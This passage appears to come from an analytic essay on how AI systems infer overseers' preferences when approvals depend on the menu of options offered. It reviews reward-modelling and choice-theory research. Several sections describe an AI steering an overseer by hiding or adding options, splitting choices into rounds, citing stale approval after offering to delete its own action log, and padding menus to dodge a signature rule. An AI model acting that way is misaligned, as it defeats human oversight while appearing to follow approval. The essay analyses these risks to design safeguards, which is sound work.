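All of this can happen even if no one's approval depends on the menu. One group always prefers concise answers and the other always prefers informative ones, so an AI that knew which group it was serving would have a fixed target. Separating people into groups would not help with the software overseer, because she is a single person who reverses her own verdict.

### Repairs for pooled judgements

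Training on pairs avoids the error in the Oppenheimer experiment, but it does not protect every method. Xu and colleagues also examine inclusive learning, which scores each answer by the logarithm of the language model's probability of writing it. Suppose there are ten ways to word an answer that 60% of people prefer, and a hundred ways to word one that 40% prefer. With enough data, the method makes each wording of the more popular answer 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other. But the less popular answer has ten times as many wordings, so the model gives the more popular answer only about 13% of the time.

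Developers who already have choices from longer lists could split them into pairs, as Xu and colleagues tentatively suggest. The simplest method, recording that the chosen answer beat each of the others, does not help, because the concise answer still beats a given informative one 30 times for every 23 losses. People who chose a different informative answer have not shown which of those two they prefer, so *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) counts such choices as zero for the pair. Complete rankings would solve the problem here, since 70% of people would rank every informative answer above the concise one.

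*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) instead drops the assumption that a person's tastes for different options are independent. It proves that choices between pairs can never reveal how those tastes are correlated. In the pet example, every pair of words splits the population evenly, as it would if tastes for the three words were unrelated. Offering all three words distinguishes the cases, because "dog" gets half the choices if tastes for "cat" and "feline" go together but only a third if all three are independent.

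Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also prove that choices from every set of three are enough to recover both the average scores and the correlations, apart from an arbitrary zero point and scale. The result assumes that scores follow a bell curve across the population and that each person picks the option with the highest score. Under these assumptions, adding an option can never make another more popular, so the model cannot represent attraction effects or the software overseer's move from waiting to patching. It can represent similarity effects.

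Near-copies of an option can distort even a reward model that learns only from pairwise comparisons. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, build on a finding that such a model ranks options by their average win rate against the other options in the data. Suppose a team of overseers prefers waiting to patching 60% of the time, splits evenly between waiting and rewriting, and prefers patching to rewriting 65% of the time. Waiting ranks first, but adding a second, nearly identical rewrite puts patching first.

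| Options in the data | Average win rate of waiting | Average win rate of patching |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, patch, one rewrite | 55% | 52.5% |
| Wait, patch, two nearly identical rewrites | 53.3% | 56.7% |

Procaccia and colleagues' remedy gives less weight to options that resemble others, so two similar rewrites count as roughly one. In a test with AI-written answers and AI judges, adding near-copies changed the scores much less under this method than under standard training. The method needs a measure of similarity, such as the distance between numerical representations of two texts, and it requires that each person value similar texts about equally.

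Reweighting does not recover the population's average score, and Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can always recover it from pairwise comparisons. If two people together choose x over y 75% of the time, each might score x higher by 1.1, or one might score x higher by 10 while the other is almost indifferent. The average gap is 1.1 in the first case and about 5 in the second, but the comparisons would look the same.

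### When the AI has the wrong menu

The logit formula also requires the AI to have the correct menu. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she never notices the cheap one. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging and higher prices.

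The mistake can lead an AI to infer the opposite of the truth. For example, suppose an overseer has a fixed dislike of risk, and waiting has a risk of 0, patching 1 and rewriting 3. One night a contract rules out waiting, so she chooses patching from {P, R}. The AI knows that she patched, and initially considers it equally likely that her score for an option is minus its risk or plus its risk. The logit formula then gives these results.

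| Options the AI thinks she had | Probability it gives to her disliking risk |
|---|---|
| Patch, rewrite (correct) | 88% |
| Wait, patch | 27% |
| Wait, patch, rewrite | 69% |

In the second row, the AI thinks she turned down the safer option, so it concludes that she probably likes risk. In the third row, it makes the same mistake about waiting, but it also knows that she turned down the riskiest option.

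Freedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations where a robot learned by watching a person cross a grid containing lava. They measured regret, which is how much worse the robot did than one that knew the person's real options. Average regret was 2.06 when the person could not take the best route and the robot's list of her options left some out, and 0.23 when the list included all her options plus some she lacked. In one of the worst cases, the person had two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that shorter routes with less lava had been available, so it inferred that she wanted long walks through lava.

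The researchers suggest erring towards a long list of assumed options and checking it with the person. But a long list caused problems in another simulation, where the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot learned badly because it thought she had rejected a lava-free route that ended elsewhere. The simulations used small artificial grids, and the simulated people always chose their best available route.

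An overseer can also appear menu-dependent because the AI is wrong about the menu. Suppose the overseer who dislikes risk waits when the choices are {W, P} or {W, R}, and patches when they are {P, R}. On the night of the contract, her choices are again {P, R} and she patches, but the AI records the menu as {W, P, R}. The four recorded choices then match the software overseer's approvals, even though the overseer who dislikes risk has the fixed ranking W, P, R.

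### Letting the score depend on the menu

Some models include the effect of the menu explicitly. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *DeepHalo* (2026), the score of an option is a sum of terms:

u(x, S) = base score of x + effects of each other option on x + effects of each pair of other options on x + …

If u(x, S) is the utility of option x on menu S, the probability of choosing x is e^(u(x, S)) divided by the sum of e^(u(y, S)) over every option y on the menu. A decoy raises the utility of the option that beats it. A compromise effect requires a term for a pair of other options, because an option is in the middle only when there is one on each side of it.

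With all its terms, the formula can reproduce any pattern of choice probabilities, so it has the same weakness as labelling each option with its whole menu. It becomes useful for predicting choices from new menus when developers can leave out the terms for larger groups. In data on shopping trips around San Francisco, Zhang and colleagues found that a model with only the terms for single options and pairs fitted people's choices almost as well as the full model. Their model also predicted new choices better than the ordinary logit model on several sets of hotel and travel data. They did not test it on judgements of AI output.

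Even with perfect data, choices reveal only relative effects. Suppose an overseer waits 75% of the time when the only options are waiting and patching, but patches three times as often as she waits when a rewrite is also listed. Listing the rewrite moves the log-odds of waiting against patching from 1.1 to −1.1. The model can recover this shift of −2.2, but not whether the rewrite made patching look better or waiting look worse, since both would change the odds in the same way.

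The base scores are no easier to isolate, because the odds on the menu {W, P} depend both on them and on how each option affects the other, and no choice separates the two. Nothing in the model supports treating the overseer's preference on the pair as her true one. The model describes her choices on both menus equally well and doesn't determine which the AI should follow when it needs a single, fixed ranking.

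Context terms can also appear in pooled data when no individual's preferences depend on the menu. Zhang and colleagues use an invented market in which half the customers want a cola and almost everyone prefers Pepsi to Coke. Coke and 7-Up sell equally when they are the only drinks, but if Pepsi is also available, 7-Up outsells Coke by fifty to one. The model correctly captures that adding Pepsi reduces Coke's sales relative to 7-Up's, but customers with fixed rankings would produce exactly these sales. A developer who wants to know whether an overseer's approval depends on the menu must therefore fit the model to her choices alone.

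### Maximal lotteries

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the score with a voting rule. For every pair of options, the rule calculates a margin, which is the number of people who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. A maximal lottery is the minimax equilibrium for these margins. Christiano proposed the same method of choosing, which may be random, for comparisons that run in a cycle. If one option beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it.

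In the main example, two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Blue beats red by three votes to two. But everyone prefers red to green, so red wins 70% of its comparisons and blue only 60%. A standard reward model therefore scores red highest, but it would score blue highest if green were not in the data. The maximal lottery picks blue with or without green.

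To test this, Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated people with these rankings. They used 2,048 comparisons to train copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. With only red and blue available, RLHF and a method that approximates maximal lotteries both taught the model to say "blue". When green was added, RLHF taught it to say "red" instead, while the other method still taught it to say "blue". In a third test, where the group's preferences formed a cycle, RLHF settled on one colour arbitrarily, while the other method produced each colour about a third of the time.

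The comparison slightly favoured the new method, which could look up the exact percentage of people who preferred one colour to another, while RLHF had to learn scores from the comparisons. With only three possible answers, this is a small advantage, but nobody could compile such a table for every pair of possible essays. (Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that RLHF violates IIA, and Xu and colleagues say that it assumes IIA. The first mean a condition like Arrow's and the second mean Luce's, so both are right.)

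The method recovers a stable way of choosing from majority preferences, provided that each person's verdict on a pair does not depend on what else is available, but the software overseer's verdicts do depend on this. When all three options are available, the method makes the AI wait, as Christiano's scheme does, although she would patch. The method cannot use her choice from all three, so it cannot help decide whether that choice or her choice from the pair should count.

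*Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow, 2025) instead uses pairs to build a ranking. A language model compares every pair of options, and each option gets one point for a win and half a point for a tie. If the AI keeps these totals when the menu shrinks, its choices always fit a ranking. This makes the AI consistent, but the method assumes the user is already consistent. This method would also make the AI wait.

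### When the chooser may have misread the menu

An overseer might also have a fixed ranking but misread some menus. Kops and Tsakas developed their model for an AI adviser that may do this, but note that it applies equally to any other adviser. The adviser interprets the menu S as some other set I(S) and picks her favourite from I(S). She may overlook options in S or imagine ones that are not there.

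Their basic assumption is that adding options to a menu never removes anything from her interpretation of it. This lets an observer infer some of her preferences. If she picks y from a small menu, she must have had y in mind. She must then also have y in mind on any larger menu that includes those options, so if she picks x there, she prefers x to y. These inferences may not reveal her full ranking. In one of their three-option examples, an observer can infer that x ranks above y, but z could rank anywhere.

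This kind of misreading cannot explain the software overseer's approvals if she would approve patching when it was the only option. She would then have patching in mind on {W, P} as well, so choosing waiting there would mean that she prefers waiting to patching. But she would then also have waiting in mind on the full menu, where choosing patching would mean that she prefers patching to waiting.

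An observer can recover her whole ranking under a stricter assumption, that her interpretation of one menu lies within her interpretation of another exactly when the first menu lies within the second. Kops and Tsakas prove that she can then make only one kind of mistake, which is to mix up the names of options in a consistent way. For example, an adviser who always confuses servers A and B will recommend B when only A is offered. The observer can find every mix-up by offering options one at a time, then correct for it. If we also assume that reinterpreting a menu she has already interpreted changes nothing, she reads every menu correctly and her choices satisfy WARP.

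Kops and Tsakas show that if an overseer can overlook different options on different menus, we can learn nothing about her preferences by assuming only that she never picks anything outside the menu, because she may have noticed only the option she picked. The software overseer might rank waiting first and have overlooked it on the full menu, or rank patching first and have overlooked it on the two-option menu. To tell which, the AI would need evidence beyond her approvals, such as a record of which options she opened before deciding.

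## When the AI draws up the menu

An AI that can't recover a single ranking could still follow the overseer's approval one menu at a time. Sen considers a similar reason not to worry about menu dependence at all: people always choose from one given menu, so what they would choose from another need not concern them.

This is fine if the AI already knows her verdict on the menu in question, but it will usually have to infer it from her verdicts on other menus. The objection also assumes that menus are given, but people often shape the ones they will face later. For example, a manager who turns down a contractor in the spring may not have the option of rewriting the software on the night it fails.

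The objection is weakest when the AI itself decides which options the overseer sees.

### One overseer, two approved results

Suppose the AI could wait, patch or rewrite, and chooses which of these to list for the overseer. She approves waiting if the AI leaves out the rewrite, but patching if the AI includes it. Either way, the AI can truthfully report that it did what she approved.

Let M be the collection of menus the AI is allowed to present. The options that can win her approval are then

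{x : x ∈ C(S) for some menu S in M}.

The table compares the software overseer with someone who has the fixed ranking W, P, R.

| Menus the AI may present | Can win with the software overseer | Can win with the fixed ranking W, P, R |
|---|---|---|
| Any menu, even with one option | W, P, R | W, P, R |
| Any menu with at least two options | W, P | W, P |
| Any menu with at least two options, including waiting | W, P | W |
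| The full menu only | P | W |

So an AI can steer even an overseer with a fixed ranking, but only by hiding an option she would prefer. To get her to approve patching, it has to leave out waiting, and she would object if she found out. For this overseer, requiring the AI to list waiting every time solves the problem.

That requirement doesn't help the software overseer, because the AI can change her verdict by hiding an option she would never take. If she later asked whether the AI had left out anything she would have chosen from the full list, the answer would be no, because she would have turned down the missing rewrite.

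AI systems already write menus for their users. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, its model Claude can ask a user up to four multiple-choice questions at a time, each with two to four options. Claude writes both the questions and the options. If ten repairs were possible, it could offer any of 375 different sets of two to four. Claude can also ask for permission to take a single action, which the user can approve or reject.

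If the AI asked the software overseer for permission to patch, she would be choosing between patching and leaving things alone, and she would refuse. She would also refuse a request to rewrite. But if the AI asked her to choose among patching, rewriting and leaving things alone, she would choose the patch, so the form of the request alone can determine what happens.

Anthropic advises developers to add an "Other" choice where users can type their own answer, which helps when the list lacks something the user wants. But the software overseer doesn't want the rewrite, so she has no reason to type it in, and she may not realise that seeing it listed would have changed her choice.

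OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduces the rules for its models' behaviour, says the models should avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda. An AI that left the rewrite off the menu to get out of work would break this rule. But an AI with no agenda still has to decide whether to list the rewrite, and its decision determines whether she waits or patches.

### Dividing a menu into rounds

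An AI can also influence the result without hiding anything, by presenting the options a few at a time. This can't happen if the overseer's choices satisfy path independence, a condition the economist Charles Plott proposed in 1973, which requires that narrowing part of a menu first doesn't change the result. The software overseer's choices don't satisfy it.

| First round | Second round | Result |
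|---|---|---|
| W against P, W wins | W against R | Wait |
| W against R, W wins | W against P | Wait |
| P against R, P wins | P against W | Wait |
| All three together | None | Patch |

The order of the pairs makes no difference to her, but dividing the menu into pairs does. An AI that asked "Should I patch this or leave it until morning?" and then "Or would you rather have a rewrite?" would end up waiting. (This assumes that she treats each question separately. If she already has the rewrite in mind during the first question, she may choose the patch.)

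With a group of overseers, the order of the comparisons can matter too. In the group whose majorities prefer waiting to patching, patching to rewriting, and rewriting to waiting, any option can win if the AI saves it for the last round. To get approval for waiting, for example, the AI would first ask the group to choose between patching and rewriting. Patching would win that round and then lose to waiting.

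Path independence implies alpha. Suppose the overseer chooses x from a menu T, and x is also in a smaller menu S contained in T. By path independence, she would still choose x if she first narrowed S to her choices from it, then chose from those and the rest of T. She can do that only if x is among her choices from S, which is what alpha requires. So if an overseer violates alpha, splitting some menu into rounds will change the result. For an overseer who always picks exactly one option, path independence is equivalent to having a ranking, since alpha alone then guarantees one.

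The condition does not protect against omissions. An overseer with the ranking W, P, R satisfies it, but she will approve patching if no round includes waiting.

### A rule for writing menus

The simplest solution is to stop letting the AI choose which options go on the menu. The company could require every request to list waiting, the smallest adequate repair and the most thorough one. The software overseer would then always see all three options and approve patching.

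However, the rule now determines which option she approves. If the company had required the menu to list only waiting and the smallest repair, she would have approved waiting. The advantage is that people choose the rule in advance, when they can discuss it, and the AI can't change it to suit a particular case.

The AI may still have to fill in the menu, because it knows more about which repairs are possible. Kops and Tsakas describe a user who asks an AI for the most interesting paper on political polarisation from the economics literature. The AI interprets "economics" more broadly than the user does, so it recommends a paper from a political science journal. The user sees the recommendation but not the interpretation behind it. An instruction to list "the most thorough repair" leaves similar room for interpretation.

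Telling the AI to list everything would give it less discretion, but could lead to worse choices. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a driver, Alice, with three possible routes. One time in ten, she mistakes the second-best route for the best. She never makes this mistake with the worst route, so if a map app shows her only the best and the worst, she always picks the best. An app that shared her ranking and showed her its top two would leave her with the same 10% chance of error she has when choosing among all three.

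Leaving out an option that is easy to confuse with the best one can therefore help. But if the app left out the best route, Alice could never take it. The model also assumes that she has a true ranking and sometimes misreads it. We don't know whether this is true of the software overseer, so we can't say whether leaving out the rewrite would prevent a mistake or cause one.

Another way to limit the AI's influence is for the overseer to score each option without seeing the others. The AI then can't change an option's score by adding or removing other options. But separate questions made Jev less accurate, and the software overseer's isolated scores favour waiting even on the full menu. The AI could also still leave out the highest-scoring option.

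### Keeping only what every menu agrees on

A more cautious AI could act only on the parts of the overseer's approval that stay the same across menus. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define a relation that picks out these parts. They wanted a way to judge what is better for people whose choices are inconsistent, without guessing at their true preferences. Their relation, P*, ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available:

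x P* y if y ∉ C(S) for every menu S that contains both x and y.

Each pair of repairs appears together on two of the software overseer's menus.

| Pair | Menus with both | What she approves | Ranking under P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| W and R | {W, R} and {W, P, R} | W, then P | W above R |
| P and R | {P, R} and {W, P, R} | P both times | P above R |
| W and P | {W, P} and {W, P, R} | W, then P | None |

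Part of her approval is therefore a fixed target. She never approves rewriting when she could wait or patch, whatever else is on the menu. The relation does not rank waiting against patching.

P* can't rank waiting against patching without contradicting one of her choices. Ranking waiting above patching would imply that she was wrong to approve patching from the full menu, and ranking patching above waiting would imply that she was wrong to approve waiting from {W, P}. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, in general, P* includes every comparison that a relation can make without contradicting some choice.

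P* also has no cycles, provided that the person chooses something from every menu. Suppose it ranked x above y, y above z, and z above x. If she were offered all three, she would have to choose one, but she never chooses an option when one ranked above it is available.

The proof depends on the overseer's choice from the menu of three. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, someone chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, but chooses a when all three are available. P* ranks a above b and b above c, and leaves a and c unranked. With only the choices from pairs, the relation would form a cycle and rule out every option. An AI that relies on pairwise comparisons would miss the choice from all three that breaks the cycle.

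#### How much does P* leave open?

Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, measured how many options P* leaves unbeaten. They used an earlier experiment in which 102 students chose payment plans from every possible menu. Of these students, 53% made cyclic choices, meaning they chose one plan over another on some menu and reversed that ranking elsewhere, directly or through other plans. For the students with inconsistent choices, P* left an average of 1.32 unbeaten plans per menu. They also studied ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people who lived alone. All of these shoppers chose inconsistently, but P* left an average of only 1.31 unbeaten options.

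An average of 1.5 options remain on the software overseer's four menus. Waiting and patching both remain on {W, P} and {W, P, R}, and one option remains on each of the other two. These averages are encouraging, but nobody designed the students' menus or the shoppers' budgets to exploit their inconsistencies. An AI that writes the menus could raise the unsettled comparisons more often than chance would.

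When two options remain, the AI still has to choose one. It could ask the overseer to decide between waiting and patching, but that would present her with the menu {W, P}, and she would tell it to wait. It could follow a default, such as choosing the option that is easier to undo, but then her approval wouldn't determine the choice.

#### One contrary verdict is enough

With twenty actions, any two appear together on 262,144 menus. P* ranks one above the other only if she would not choose the lower one from any of these menus. One careless choice from a long menu could remove a ranking that would hold on all the others. The definition is stricter still when the way the AI presents a menu can affect her choice, because Bernheim and Rangel require the ranking to hold for every order of the options and every default.

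They therefore allow an analyst to discard choices that a person made while misunderstanding the menu. For example, if someone chooses differently after reading information in a dark room, the analyst can ignore that choice. The analyst can also ignore a choice if the person says she overlooked something or fails a simple test of what she knew. Discarding a choice can add comparisons to P* but never remove them.

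This gives whoever discards the choices a good deal of power. If the AI dismisses the software overseer's verdict on the full menu as confused, P* will rank waiting above patching. If it dismisses her verdict on {W, P} instead, P* will rank patching above waiting. The AI could also get either ranking by never showing her one of the menus. Someone other than the AI should therefore choose which menus to test and which answers to discard.

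Bernheim and Rangel also describe a case where misunderstanding is harder to establish. A shopper takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Perhaps the long list overwhelmed him and he would have been happier with the strawberry, or perhaps he really prefers to buy nothing. His choices are consistent with both explanations, so P* leaves the two options unranked.

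### Approving the menu as well

Drawing up a list is also an action, so an approval-directed AI could ask the overseer to approve the list too. Before asking about the repair, it might ask whether she wants to choose from {W, P} or {W, P, R}.

If the overseer has a fixed ranking of options, comparing menus is easy. In *Path independent choice and the ranking of opportunity sets*, Ryan (2014) describes the usual principle that one menu is at least as good as another if it contains one of the best options from the two combined. He extends the principle to people whose choices are path independent, even if no ranking explains those choices.

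The software overseer's choices aren't path independent, and applying the principle to them gives odd results. Together, {W, P} and {W, P, R} contain all three options, from which she would choose patching. Both menus include patching, so the principle treats them as equally good, yet she would wait if offered the first and patch if offered the second. The principle also ranks {W, P} above {W, R} because only {W, P} includes patching, although she would wait if offered either.

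Asking the overseer whether she wants the rewrite on the list raises another problem. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice between menus is just another choice situation, with every option from those menus available and an extra step in the procedure. The overseer has to know about the rewrite to answer, which puts her in much the same position as if she had seen the full menu. Asking her may therefore determine her answer.

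The AI also has to decide which menus to offer her, and she might want to approve that list as well. The three repairs can form four menus of at least two options, which can form 11 lists of at least two menus, which can form 2,036 lists at the next level. Bernheim and Rangel say that such a sequence has "no logical stopping point". Continuing it may not settle anything either, because her choices at one level may conflict with those at the next.

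They conclude that giving priority to choices about choices would be arbitrary. That objection is fair if the aim is to discover what is best for someone from her choices alone. An overseer with the authority to run a system has more freedom, because she can adopt a rule for writing menus, as a committee adopts rules for its meetings, without first proving that her views about procedure are more reliable than her views about repairs. But the rule then rests on her authority, and it may still favour the wrong repair.

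Her preference between menus may also reflect how it feels to choose from them, rather than the results. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, studied feelings that come from making a choice, such as guilt, pride and anxiety. In a laboratory experiment on sharing money and in surveys about important economic decisions, they found that people's choices, including choices between menus, are a misleading measure of their welfare because their preferences depend on the options available. The software overseer might ask for the short list because turning down a rewrite makes her feel negligent. The AI would then learn from her request how she feels about refusing a rewrite, but not whether it should wait or patch.

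### When a verdict should change with the menu

Acting only on stable approval is the wrong policy when the overseer learns something from the menu itself. In the full-server example, she lets the AI compress old files when the only alternative is to call an engineer, but she calls the engineer if the AI also offers to delete the log of its own actions. P* leaves compressing the files and calling the engineer unranked, because she has chosen each when the other was available. An AI that had just offered to delete its log could therefore compress the files anyway and cite her approval from the shorter menu.

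That would be perverse, because she knew more when she chose the engineer. In Bernheim and Rangel's definition, a menu depends on the information available to the chooser as well as on the objects. If she learns from the longer list that the AI may be untrustworthy, compressing the files is no longer the same option. A better test is whether her choice changes between menus when she has the same information each time. The AI, or preferably someone else, could tell her about the proposed deletion and then ask her to choose from the short list. If she still calls the engineer, the information explains her change of mind.

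Menus become less informative if the AI knows how she will interpret them. An AI that wanted her approval would never offer to delete the log. Suppose that no AI, trustworthy or not, ever lists the deletion. Its absence then tells her nothing, so the chance that the AI is untrustworthy stays at 5%, and letting it compress the files has an expected value of

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5.

She should still approve, but she has lost the warning that would have made her call the engineer. She would need evidence outside the AI's control, such as an independent record of the commands it considered.

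Norms that refer to the menu have a similar weakness. An AI could add a rewrite that nobody would choose so that, under the signature rule, the patch would no longer need a signature. Her approval would follow the rule exactly, but the rule would no longer protect the company from hasty repairs. The company could instead require a signature for any repair that changes more than a set number of lines, so that adding a larger repair to the list would not affect whether the patch needs one.
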